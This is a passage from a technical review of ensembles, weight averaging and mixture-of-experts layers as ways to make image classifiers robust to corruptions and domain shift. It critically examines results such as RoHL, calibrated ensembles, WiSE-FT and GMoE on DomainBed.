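| Two networks, each also trained on noise, blur and contrast changes | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| A noise-and-blur specialist and a contrast specialist | 11.4% | 28.4% |
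| The same specialists, with the smoothness penalty on the first | 11.7% | 25.9% |

The total gain between the top and bottom rows is 13.2 points. Training both networks in an ordinary pair on all the extra augmentations provides 10.1 of those points, so about three quarters of the gain requires no specialists. Dividing the augmentations between specialists adds 0.6 points, and the penalty adds the other 2.5. Saikia and colleagues don't report how much the results for these pairs vary across repeated training runs, so the 0.6-point difference could be chance.

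The split depends on the order of the steps, because the penalty and the noise-and-blur training address some of the same corruptions. On its own, the penalty lowered a single network's corruption error by 5.0 points, from 40.9% to 35.9%. When combined with noise-and-blur training, it lowered the error by only 1.0 point, from 32.5% to 31.5%. The penalty would probably have received a larger share of the credit if the table had introduced it before the augmentations.

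The penalty's 2.5 points are also hard to attribute to specialisation. The penalty improved the pair more than it improved the specialist alone, perhaps because it made the two members' errors more different. But Saikia and colleagues did not test an ordinary pair in which both members had the penalty and all the augmentations. Such a pair might match the specialists or do worse, since the penalty raises errors on clean images and under low-frequency corruptions. Networks with the penalty also trained for 150 passes through the data instead of 75, because they took longer to converge.

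Dividing the augmentations may help so little because it produces a weak member. The specialists do gain a lot from averaging. Without the penalty, their pair had an error 7.4 points below the average of its members and 4.1 points below the better one, whereas pairing two plain AugMix networks gained only 1.8 points. But the contrast specialist has an error of 39.1% on its own, and a network trained on all the augmentations is probably much better. Saikia and colleagues do not report that network's error, but if pairing such networks also gains about 1.8 points, one of them would have an error of around 31%. The specialists' greater diversity would then do little more than make up for the weaker member.

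The missing score also matters because a single noise-and-blur specialist has an error of 32.5% on corrupted images, 6.6 points lower than the ordinary AugMix pair, and uses half the computation. The specialist does worse on clean images, but a single network trained on all the augmentations might avoid most of that loss of accuracy, as a pair of such networks did.

Whether the specialists are worth using also depends on how many images are corrupted. Dividing the augmentations between the two networks made the pair 0.4 points worse on clean images and 0.6 points better on corrupted ones than the ordinary pair that had the same augmentations. If corruptions are as severe as in the test, the specialists do better overall only when more than 40% of images are corrupted. For the full RoHL recipe, which is 0.7 points worse on clean images and 3.1 points better on corrupted ones, the threshold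 is about 18%.

### The full ImageNet result

Saikia and colleagues then used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a 50-layer network. They added DeepAugment, which creates distorted training images by passing photos through image-processing networks with randomly altered weights. The corruption scores here measure error relative to an older network, AlexNet, whose score is set at 100, so they are not comparable with the ImageNet-100 percentages.

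An ordinary pair trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 51.9. Replacing one member with a network that had the smoothness penalty lowered the score to 49.7, and further training with the augmentations divided between the two members lowered it to 47.9. When the changes are made in this order, the penalty accounts for 2.2 of the 4.0 points. The other 1.8 points come from the extra augmentations and their division, and these two effects can't be separated because no ordinary pair on full ImageNet had extra training on noise, blur or contrast. The result supports the RoHL recipe as a whole, but it cannot show that specialists are better than equally trained generalists.

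The clearest sign that the specialists fail on different images is the gain from averaging them. Separately they scored 52.6 and 52.8 (lower is better), only slightly better than the 53.6 of a single network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. Averaging them gained 4.7 points over the better specialist, while averaging two generalists gained 1.7 over the single network. Clean error was also lower, at 22.7% compared with 24.0% for the pair of generalists, so the loss of clean accuracy seen on ImageNet-100 did not recur.

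### When the training images resemble the test

The usual test for these methods is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to ImageNet photos. It is meant to measure how a network performs on corruptions absent from its training. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore left contrast, brightness, noise and blur operations out of AugMix. RoHL uses several of them, including contrast changes and Gaussian noise, which are both among the 15 test corruptions, and Gaussian blur, which closely resembles the test's defocus blur.

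When Saikia and colleagues added the divided augmentations to the pair that already had the penalty, its scores on the 15 corruptions improved by a total of 26 points. Contrast accounted for 11 of those points and the three kinds of noise for 15. Changes on the other 11 corruptions cancelled out in the rounded figures. For example, JPEG compression improved by 7 points, but motion blur worsened by 9 and zoom blur by 8. Fog and snow did not change. On full ImageNet, the net benefit of this step came entirely from corruptions that were in the training data or very similar to it. The gain from the penalty, which involves no altered images, was spread more widely, and no score got worse.

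Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training isn't enough to avoid this problem. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that overlaying slightly shifted copies of an image improves accuracy under motion blur, because the overlaid copies look like blur even though no training image is blurred.

To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues recorded how each image change shifts a trained classifier's internal features. For each training recipe, they sampled 100,000 augmentations and found the distance from the test corruption to the closest one. They used the closest because a network can learn to handle a corruption from a few similar examples. Across 512 recipes, a shorter distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

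They built a second test from ten corruptions that differ from those in ImageNet-C but are about equally hard for a network with standard training. The error rates below are not relative to AlexNet's.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Noise added to random patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% |

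Noise training beat standard training by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the dissimilar corruptions. AugMix with DeepAugment, a broader recipe, kept more of its advantage, which fell from 17.1 points to 9.4. On full ImageNet, the ordinary pair compared with RoHL uses the same recipe, so its resemblance to the test corruptions favours both pairs, but the added noise and contrast training favours only RoHL.

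Saikia and colleagues did not test RoHL on the dissimilar corruptions, though the test is straightforward and researchers use it for single networks. For example, *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) tests on both kinds of corruption and excludes the test sets' noise types from its noise training.

Specialists trained for particular disturbances have shown the same limit in simulated robot control. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) describes experts trained for a robot whose torso had three or five times its usual mass. The experts did not improve on the original controller under four other changes, including lower friction and weaker gears. A gate limited the harm by rejecting the experts about 99% of the time for changes in friction and damping.

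### Real weather, drawings and unusual poses

Real bad weather is a better test of RoHL than artificial noise because its training images contained no bad weather. Saikia and colleagues trained their networks further on objects cut from driving scenes in clear weather, then tested them on DAWN, a set of 1,000 traffic photos taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. The average error was 16.2% for the ordinary pair and 14.5% for RoHL. The error fell most in snow, from 13.5% to 10.6%, and hardly changed in rain. On another set of driving scenes with milder weather, the error fell only from 6.4% to 6.2%.

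This gain is evidence that the recipe carries over to real corruptions, but it is not separate evidence for specialists, because the ordinary pair again lacked the penalty and the extra augmentations. The results for locating objects in a whole scene were more mixed. Average precision, where higher is better, rose from 24.2 to 33.4 in snow but fell from 26.2 to 24.9 in rain and from 25.4 to 24.9 in fog.

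RoHL gained less on shifts unrelated to image quality. Its error was 0.7 points lower than the ordinary pair's on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sketches and other artistic renditions, and 1.5 points lower on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and settings. Saikia and colleagues call these gains marginal and expected, since their training does not cover changes of style or pose. RoHL was also 1.3 points better on clean ImageNet photos, so it would probably do somewhat better on other photos even without any extra robustness.

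A single network can sometimes do better than RoHL if it is adjusted to the test images. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages recorded in training, and an engineer can recompute those averages from unlabelled test images. With this adjustment, one network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 45.4 on ImageNet-C, better than the unadjusted RoHL pair's 47.9. Its error on the DAWN photos was 13.6%, compared with RoHL's 14.5%. RoHL improved to 41.2 and 12.4% with the same adjustment, so the methods work together. But the adjustment requires a collection of images from the new conditions, which a user may not have.

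### Other combinations of corruption specialists

A gate might recover the better specialist's advantage if plain averaging wastes it. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10 in *A Winning Hand* (2021), using compressed networks, half trained with AugMix and half with Gaussian noise. Their gate compares the frequency content of 100 test images with that of each group's training images, then uses only the group with the closer match. With two networks, gating ran only one of them and was on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than plain averaging.

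The gate evaluates 100 images at once, which suits a benchmark sorted by corruption better than a stream of images with mixed corruptions. *MoETTA* (2025) addresses mixed streams, but it uses experts that keep adjusting during the test rather than specialists trained in advance. Diffenderfer and colleagues also trained no network on both AugMix and Gaussian noise, so their gain over single networks has the same possible explanation as RoHL's.

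The RoHL paper argues theoretically that a suitable gate is "provably better" than a single classifier. It proves that the robustness lost between training and test is at most the distance between the augmented training images and the corrupted test images, averaged over the gate's choices. A gate that picks the closest specialist minimizes this limit, but a smaller limit does not guarantee a smaller loss. The guarantee also depends on how closely the training augmentations match the test corruptions, which is where RoHL's artificial results are weakest.

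In *RobuMTL*, Shaffee and Reda (2026) supply one of the missing comparators. They trained a separate set of small weight adjustments for each of six conditions: clean images, rain, snow, fog, noise and blur. A small classifier estimates which disturbance an image has, and the system then merges the relevant adjustments into a shared network, which performs four tasks, including outlining objects and estimating surface orientation.

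Shaffee and Reda compared RobuMTL with single networks trained on all six conditions. Their baseline was four separate networks of similar size, one per task, trained on the same data. On disturbed images, RobuMTL scored 1.5% better than this baseline on average, a shared network with one set of adjustments scored 4.5% worse, and a fully retrained shared network scored 2.6% worse. So the specialists beat the stronger single network by about 4 points, and different training images cannot explain the gap. The networks are about the same size when running, with 30 to 31 million parameters, but that count covers only the merged network, not all six stored sets of adjustments.

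A version with additional specialised parts did especially well on images with both rain and fog, scoring 44% better than the four separate networks. The shared network with one set of adjustments scored 16% better than the separate networks. This is a mild form of unseen shift, because each disturbance was in the training data. The other tests used the same artificial disturbances as the training, and Shaffee and Reda leave real weather to future work.

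In the RobuMTL experiments, plain averaging of the adjustments did much worse than weighting them by the classifier's scores. This does not contradict RoHL's use of a plain average, because RobuMTL averages weights before running one network, whereas RoHL runs two complete networks and averages their outputs.

*RobuMTL* does not compare its method with an ordinary ensemble, so it leaves open whether several generalists trained on all six conditions would do as well. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) reports a corruption error 4.2 points lower than that of ordinary ensembles on ImageNet-C. However, its method removes members that behave too similarly on corrupted images, so the result is evidence for diversity, not specifically for training each member against a different corruption. The closest test of such training is still RoHL's comparison on ImageNet-100, where dividing the same augmentations between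 two members gained 0.6 points.

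## Averaging a standard network with one trained for shifted data

Saikia and colleagues divided kinds of corruption between two networks. Another approach pairs a network that does better on familiar data with one that does better on shifted data. Such pairs are common because many techniques that raise accuracy on shifted data lower it on familiar data. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested whether averaging the two networks' predictions keeps the strengths of both. They call the first network the standard model and the second the robust model.

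The robust models were made in different ways. For satellite data, the robust model ignored extra inputs such as climate records, which help in the training region but can mislead elsewhere. For some photo collections, the standard model retrained every layer of an existing network, while the robust model retrained only the last. For ImageNet, the robust model was CLIP, a network pre-trained on captioned pictures from the web. Without any training on ImageNet, CLIP classifies a photo by matching it with captions such as "photo of an apple". The standard model was CLIP after further training (fine-tuning) on ImageNet.

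### Calibrating before averaging

Neural networks are often overconfident, and two networks trained in different ways may be overconfident to different degrees. Kumar and colleagues therefore calibrate each member first, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. They use only in-distribution examples held back from training, since a user may have no labelled examples of the shift to come. The procedure has five steps:

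1. Divide one member's raw scores by a number T, known as the temperature, and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function.
2. Find the member's mean confidence, which is its highest class probability averaged over the held-back examples.
3. Adjust T until the mean confidence equals the member's accuracy on those examples.
4. Do the same for the other member, which gets its own temperature.
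5. For each new input, average the two members' probabilities and choose the class with the highest result.

Suppose a member gives two classes raw scores of 4 and 0. With T = 1, the first class has a probability of 98%. With T = 2, the scores become 2 and 0, and the probability falls to 88%. The first class still ranks first, so calibration doesn't change the member's own answers, only how strongly the member affects the average.

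### How much the pair gains

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on eleven natural shifts. These included satellite data from a new continent, animal photos from new cameras, and photos of brown and polar bears where the training set had black and sloth bears.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated average of both | 90.3% | 74.5% |

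On shifted data, the average is 9.3 points better than the standard model but only 2.2 points better than the robust model. The smaller figure is the gain from averaging, because anyone who can build the pair already has the robust model.

Almost half of those 2.2 points come from ImageNetV2, where the "robust" model scored 61.9% on shifted data, against the standard model's 71.5%. Compared with the better of the two models on each test, the average gained about 1.4 points on shifted data and 0.5 in-distribution. These gains are modest but fairly consistent. The average matched or beat both models on ten of the eleven shifts and came close to the better one on the other. A user also doesn't have to know in advance which model will do better.

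Part of the gain could come from averaging any two networks. To check, Kumar and colleagues also averaged two standard models with each other, and two robust models with each other, on six of the datasets, calibrating each model.

| Pair | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| Two robust models | 89.7% | 76.2% |
| One of each | 91.8% | 76.5% |

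On shifted data, the mixed pair beat the robust pair by only 0.3 points, scoring higher on three datasets and lower on three. Mixing therefore improves robustness almost no more than adding a second robust model does. On in-distribution data, the mixed pair was 2.1 points better, which may matter more than the gain under shift to a user who mostly sees familiar inputs.

On three datasets, Kumar and colleagues compared the pair with self-training, which is meant to reach the same compromise with a single network that learns partly from labels other models have assigned to unlabelled data. They did not test a larger single network. The pair did better in-distribution on all three datasets. On shifted data it did better on one and worse on two, and the two methods were nearly equal on average. Self-training needs a large supply of unlabelled data, while the pair needs twice the computation for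 each prediction.

### When a misleading cue disappears or reverses

Suppose two networks must tell wolves from dogs. In the training photos, wolves stand on snow and dogs on grass. The standard model relies on the background, and the robust model on the animal's shape. Each network's evidence can be expressed as log-odds, the logit of the probability it gives the right answer. Zero means that the network is undecided, and a negative number means that it favours the wrong answer. For three photos of a wolf, the numbers might be:

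| Background | Robust model | Standard model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, as in training | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| A bare wall, so the cue is absent | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Grass, so the cue is reversed | +2 | −3 | −1 |

The sum is positive for the first two photos, so the pair answers "wolf". On grass, the standard model's mistake outweighs the robust model's correct answer. Kumar and colleagues average probabilities rather than adding log-odds, but with two classes and equal weights both rules always choose the same answer. With more classes, their answers can differ. On ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions, averaging calibrated probabilities scored 77.9% and adding calibrated log-odds scored 73.7%.

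Adding log-odds is the best possible way to combine the two members under certain conditions. Both must be calibrated, the classes must be equally common, and the members' outputs must be independent once the right answer is known. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | both outputs) ∝ P(y | robust output) × P(y | standard output)

and multiplying probabilities amounts to adding their logarithms. Independence is a strong assumption for real networks, since a blurred photo is likely to make both members unsure.

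Under the same independence assumption, Kumar and colleagues prove results for three kinds of shift. If the cue is absent and the standard model favors no answer, the pair gives exactly the robust model's answers, so averaging neither helps nor hurts compared with using the robust model alone. If the cue is only weaker than before, the pair is at least as accurate as either member, because the standard model can still correct some of the robust model's mistakes. For example, a wrong score of −1 from the robust model and a correct score of +1.5 from the standard model add up to +0.5. If the cue is reversed, the pair's accuracy lies between those of its members.

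Three tests with reversed cues fit the last result. In Waterbirds, experimenters swapped the land and water backgrounds previously paired with each type of bird. In MNLI, words such as "never" accompanied contradictions in training but not in the test. In CivilComments, a mention of Christian identity was the misleading cue for whether a comment was toxic. The scores are accuracies on the worst-performing group of examples.

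| Test | Standard | Robust | Calibrated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.4% | 88.1% | 81.1% |
| MNLI | 65.5% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| CivilComments | 56.8% | 84.2% | 71.8% |

The average was about 8 points worse than the robust model across these tests. Adding them to the eleven natural shifts shrinks the average's overall lead over the robust model to 0.1 points. The robust model alone is the better choice for someone who expects reversed cues.

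### When one member is overconfident

An overconfident member can dominate the average. Suppose the robust model has log-odds of +2 for the right answer and the standard model has −1. The sum is +1, so the pair is right. If the standard model's log-odds are inflated by a factor of three, its −1 becomes −3, the sum becomes −1, and the pair is wrong. The larger this factor, the more closely the pair's predictions match the standard model's.

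Across all fourteen tests, calibration raised the pair's shifted accuracy from 73.1% to 74.7%. Almost all of the gain came from two tests, Waterbirds and DomainNet. In DomainNet, where the training images were sketches and the test images were photos, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 86.1%. Before calibration, the gap between confidence and accuracy on those photos averaged 29.5 points for the standard model and 1.8 for the robust one. On the other twelve tests, calibration gained about 0.1 points on average, so it seems to help mainly when one model is badly overconfident.

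Choosing the members' weights to maximise in-distribution accuracy worked less well, with 72.1% accuracy on shifted data. The standard model is more accurate on in-distribution examples, so this method tends to give it too much weight. On ImageNet-R, weights chosen this way scored 64.0%, compared with 77.9% for the calibrated average.

Calibrating a network on familiar data does not guarantee that it will stay calibrated after a shift. Calibration sets one temperature for a whole dataset, and a misleading cue can leave the network just as confident when its answers become wrong. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, the average calibration error was 1.6% for the standard models and 2.3% for the robust ones in-distribution, but 11.3% and 6.8% on shifted data. The less accurate model can also be the more confident one. On satellite data from Africa, the standard model had a mean confidence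 of 72% and an accuracy of 56%, while the robust model had a mean confidence of 66% and an accuracy of 60%.

Other researchers have found the same problem. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023), Lin, Tan and colleagues calibrated a fine-tuned CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that an older network misclassified. The model's confidence was above 60%, but its accuracy was below 40%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling improved the calibration of satellite-image models on clean images but not on cloudy ones, where one group's average error rose from 0.400 to 0.403.

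The pair can still do well because its prediction depends on the members' relative confidence on each input. If a shift makes both members' log-odds too large by the same factor, their sum keeps the same sign. On the African data, the pair scored 60.8%, slightly above both members. But relative confidence is misleading when only one member is overconfident. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes combining language models by giving more weight to those that were more certain of the next word. On shifted text, none of the weightings beat a plain average, probably because a confident prediction that differs from the others may be either right or wrong.

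### Can averaging weaken a misleading cue?

Reversed cues do less harm when the networks being averaged rely on different ones. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a brown dog on grass. One network associates grass with cows, and scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Another associates brown fur with camels, and scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but averaging their scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so dog correctly ranks highest. In an experiment on digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, each a misleading cue, two networks scored about 71% and 72% after a shift, and averaging them gave 79%. With only one coloured cue, averaging helped little because both networks had learned it.

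In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) tested ordinary ensembles on images with misleading backgrounds. The images were black digits on photographs. In training, each digit had its own eight backgrounds, so a network could identify the digit from the background alone. The test assigned the same backgrounds to different digits. One small network scored 71.3%, and an ensemble that averaged eight such networks scored 88.4%. The share of answers that matched the digit paired with the background in training fell from 26.9% to 16.3%.

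This is the largest gain from a range of settings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.4 to 26.8 points. With four backgrounds per digit, accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more, a single network already scored over 91%. The result also depends on using squared error, an unusual loss for classifiers. With cross-entropy, the more common loss, both one network and eight scored about 38% in the eight-background setting.

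Hidayat also compared two averaged networks with one larger network that had about as many parameters in total. With 16 backgrounds per digit, the larger network was 25.4 points more accurate. But the interval is again wide, from 7.4 to 42.5 points, and these networks were a different type from the eight in the main experiment. Hidayat also excluded runs that did poorly in-distribution, including 6 of 20 for the smaller network. The thesis shows that averaging can reduce the effect of a reversed cue and that a larger network can sometimes reduce it more, but a single artificial dataset is weak evidence of how often either happens in practice.

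Hidayat's result does not contradict the reversed-cue results of Kumar and colleagues. Hidayat compared the ensemble with one of its own ordinary members, whereas Kumar's pair did worse than a robust model trained to avoid the cue.

### Averaging weights instead of outputs

A pair of networks needs twice the computation of one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, avoid this cost by averaging the members' weights, meaning the numbers inside the networks, and running the single network that results:

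θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

Here θ₀ holds the weights of the pre-trained model, θ₁ holds those of the same model after fine-tuning, and α sets how much each contributes to the average. The method, called WiSE-FT, works because the second model started from the first. Averaging all the weights of two networks trained separately typically gives a network no better than an untrained one. The two models also need the same architecture, which averaging their outputs would not require.

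For one version of CLIP, Lin and colleagues report average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet: 58.1% for the pre-trained model, 53.8% for the fine-tuned model, and 63.0% for a model that averages their weights equally. The averaged model beat the pre-trained model by 4.9 points and was also slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet itself. The 4.9-point gain is larger than the one Kumar and colleagues found across their datasets, and the averaged model takes half as much computation to run.

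These models also have effective robustness, unlike the ordinary ensembles that Abe and colleagues tested. But CLIP was already well above the trend line before any averaging, because it was pre-trained on varied web images. Fine-tuning on ImageNet alone loses some of this robustness, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones recovers it. The effective robustness therefore cannot all be attributed to averaging.

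Averaging weights does not generally give the same predictions as averaging outputs. *BUMP* (2026) reports a clear gap between the two for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues found that weight averaging did better than output averaging on shifted versions of ImageNet, but no better on unrelated tasks such as recognising foods and car models. In their simplified theory, averaging weights makes a feature that both members use count four times as much as a feature that only one uses, while averaging outputs makes it count twice as much. The extra emphasis helps if the shared features are the reliable ones, as Lin and colleagues conjecture. For two specialists in a physics simulation, *Discovering Physical Directions in Weight Space* (2026) reports nearly equal errors, 0.165 for averaged weights and 0.164 for averaged outputs.

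The strength of the pre-trained member matters too. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that an equal mix helped on DomainNet, where CLIP does well without fine-tuning. On iWildCam, a wildlife photo dataset where CLIP does poorly, fine-tuned models did better without the mixing. On the same dataset, Wortsman and colleagues had found a gain of 6.2 points over fine-tuning, possibly because they used a stronger version of CLIP.

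Averaging can also add little when the fine-tuning method is already good. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned with a newer method scored 63.2% on shifted versions of ImageNet without averaging. Averaging its weights with the pre-trained weights raised this to 63.5%. A model fine-tuned with an older method scored 62.3% even with averaging.

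Finally, the way α is chosen can inflate the results. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift, and the 2025 fine-tuning experiment chose α on in-distribution data. Both methods are fair, but *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which describes a model for finding fashion products, chose α on the same benchmarks it used for evaluation. Lin and colleagues did something similar when testing whether overconfidence holds WiSE-FT back. They raised accuracy from 63.0% to 64.1% by shrinking the fine-tuned model's contribution, but they picked the best α separately for each shifted test set. A user facing a new shift would have no labelled examples for making that choice.

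## Mixture-of-experts layers tested on unseen visual domains

Averaging a standard network with a robust one gives both the same weight on every photo, even when a misleading cue has made one of them wrong. A gate can change the weights for each input. In many recent models, the gate is inside a single network and picks among small expert networks for each piece of an image. Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners*, tested a classifier with two such layers on eight image datasets, each time on a domain left out of training. It beat the ordinary network it was built on in all eight, by about two points on average, but it had 56% more parameters.

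### How a sparse layer works

The ordinary network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. Each of its blocks has two stages. An attention stage passes information between patches, and a small feed-forward network then processes each patch separately. A sparse mixture-of-experts layer replaces that feed-forward network with N of them, the experts, and adds a gate. For each patch x, the gate scores the experts, turns the scores into softmax weights and keeps only the k largest. Those k experts then process the patch, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. With Eᵢ for the experts and W for the gate's learned numbers,

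output(x) = Σ Gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), where G(x) = top-k(softmax(Wx))

GMoE, the model Li and colleagues built, has six experts in each such layer and uses k = 2. If the weights for a patch are 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the output is 0.40 E₁(x) + 0.25 E₂(x), and the other four experts are not run. The next patch may go to a different pair. GMoE also replaces the plain score Wx with a cosine score, which compares the direction of the patch's vector with a learned direction for each expert. Li and colleagues expected a plain gate to sort patches by drawing style, so that clip-art patches would go to the same experts regardless of what they showed.

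Without some correction, a gate tends to send most patches to a few experts, which then learn fastest and attract still more. Two penalties in the training loss counteract this. The first adds up the weights the gate gives each expert over a batch of images and penalises differences between the totals. Equal totals can still leave an expert unused, as Li and colleagues show with an example of three patches and four experts. One expert scores 0.4 on every patch. Each of the others scores 0.9 on one patch and 0.1 and 0.2 on the remaining two. All four totals are 1.2, yet with k = 1 the gate never picks the first expert. The second penalty therefore evens out how many patches each expert is likely to receive.

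Training adjusts the gate and all the experts together, on images from every training domain, whereas a gate over complete models combines models that were trained separately. No term in the loss requires an expert on sketches or on night photos, and the penalties spread the work evenly whether or not the data divide naturally. The experts therefore may not specialise in a way a person would recognise, though sometimes they do. When Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) trained mixtures on CIFAR-10 in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, most experts came to handle one or two classes, while one or two experts contributed more broadly.

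A mixture can predict well even if its experts haven't learned the true division of a task, because changes in one expert can cancel changes in another. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) analyses how accurately the true experts can be recovered from data that a mixture generated. Its upper bound on the error is proportional to Δ^−(2k−2) when all k experts are active on every input, and to Δ^−(2K−2) when only K are active, where Δ is the smallest difference between two experts. For six experts and Δ = 0.5, the factor is 1,024 with all six active and 4 with two active, ignoring other constants. Sparse routing thus gives a better guarantee of identifying the experts, at least on inputs where they are active. The analysis assumes a single input distribution, so it doesn't address accuracy on shifted data.

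### The argument from if-then rules

Li and colleagues argue that gating suits unfamiliar domains because objects keep their parts when their appearance changes. In photos, grey skin is often enough to identify an elephant. Cartoons and sketches may lack it but keep the large ears, tusks and trunk. A network that checks for such parts needs rules of the form "if the patch shows a tusk, examine its shape". A gated layer can implement these rules because the gate can test the condition and the chosen expert can carry out the action.

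To make the argument precise, they split a task into steps and match each step to one module of the network:

alignment value = number of modules × training examples needed for the hardest step

A lower value is better. By Li and colleagues' first theorem, the network will probably be right on the test domain if this value for a reliable rule is no larger than the number of training examples, and probably wrong if the same is true for a misleading rule. A second theorem gives the value for a gated layer with k = 1. The multiplier is the number of modules, which is N + 1 counting the gate. Adding experts makes each expert's job simpler but also raises the multiplier, from 2 with one expert to 7 with six. Six experts therefore have the lower value only if the hardest step needs less than two sevenths as many examples as it does with one expert, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The proof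 also assumes that the modules are trained one after another with the correct intermediate answers, which Li and colleagues call impractical.

The most important assumption is that the features in the test images fall within the range of those in training. For every feature value s, there must be a constant C such that

p_test(s) / p_train(s) ≤ C

If a network errs on 1% of the training distribution and C is 5, it errs on at most 5% of the test distribution. If the test images contain a feature that never occurred in training, no such C exists and the guarantee does not hold. Li and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable, since even a quick doodle of an elephant has the ears and trunk seen in other domains. But when they trained GMoE only on paintings, it classified just 5.3% of doodles correctly, barely more than the 5.0% for the dense transformer, which has no experts.

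To show that experts learn parts, Li and colleagues trained GMoE on bird photos with labelled body parts and on versions of those photos in three artistic styles. They recorded which expert processed the nine patches nearest each part. Some experts received mostly background, one the beak and tail, and another both legs. The same expert usually handled the same part in every style. This fits the if-then account, although the division is not very tidy. Li and colleagues attribute both wings to expert 4 in one passage and to expert 3 in another. The experiment cannot show that dividing birds into parts makes the network more robust. A comparison with a gate that assigns patches at random would be more informative.

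### Gains over the dense transformer

The accuracy tests use DomainBed, a benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Each of its datasets shows the same classes in several domains. An experimenter trains on all domains but one, tests on the held-out domain, and repeats this for each domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks under equal conditions and found that none of eight methods designed for new domains beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, so a consistent gain of two points is unusual.

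The table shows accuracy on held-out domains. ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters.

| Dataset and its domains | ResNet-50 | Dense transformer | GMoE | Gain over dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 85.7% | 86.2% | 88.1% | 1.9 |
| VLCS: four photo collections | 77.4% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 0.5 |
| OfficeHome: four styles of picture | 67.5% | 72.2% | 74.2% | 2.0 |
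| TerraIncognita: camera traps at four sites | 47.2% | 42.0% | 48.5% | 6.5 |
| DomainNet: six styles of picture | 41.2% | 42.4% | 44.6% | 2.2 |
| SVIRO: simulated rear seats of ten cars | 85.7% | 89.6% | 90.3% | 0.7 |
| Camelyon: tissue slides from five hospitals | 93.1% | 91.1% | 93.7% | 2.6 |
| FMOW: satellite images of six regions | 40.6% | 44.8% | 46.6% | 1.8 |

GMoE beats ResNet-50 by 3.5 points on average and the dense transformer by 2.3, so about a third of its lead over ResNet-50 comes from the transformer rather than the experts. For DomainNet, the table shows all three networks after 5,000 training steps. In the GMoE paper's main comparison, GMoE was trained for 15,000 steps and ResNet-50 for 5,000, which widens GMoE's lead on DomainNet from 3.4 points to 7.5. When both transformers are trained for 15,000 steps, GMoE beats the dense one by 1.4 points.

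GMoE's two largest gains over the dense transformer were on TerraIncognita and Camelyon, where the dense transformer did worse than ResNet-50. GMoE beat ResNet-50 by only 1.3 and 0.6 points on these datasets. A ResNet-50 with better pretraining reached 49.9% on TerraIncognita, more than GMoE. Part of GMoE's average gain may therefore come from fixing a weakness of this particular transformer. Without TerraIncognita, the average gain over the dense model falls to 1.7 points.

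Li and colleagues also trained models on one DomainNet style at a time and tested them on the other five. They report that GMoE trained on paintings improved on ResNet-50 by 10.5% on new paintings and by 42.3% on other styles, and conclude that it is especially good under shift. The second figure is an average of relative improvements, and two thirds of it comes from doodles, where accuracy rose from 2.2% to 5.3%. Averaged over all six training styles, GMoE beat the dense transformer by 0.7 percentage points on the style used for training and by 0.6 points on the others. Gains this similar give little reason to expect effective robustness, though measuring it would require a trend line.

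### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

Experimenters usually train several versions of a model with different settings and report one. Suppose version A scores 90% on the training domains and 45% at a new camera site, while version B scores 89% and 50%. An engineer with no labelled photos from the new site would choose A, but an experimenter who checks the scores there before choosing would pick B and report a score five points higher.

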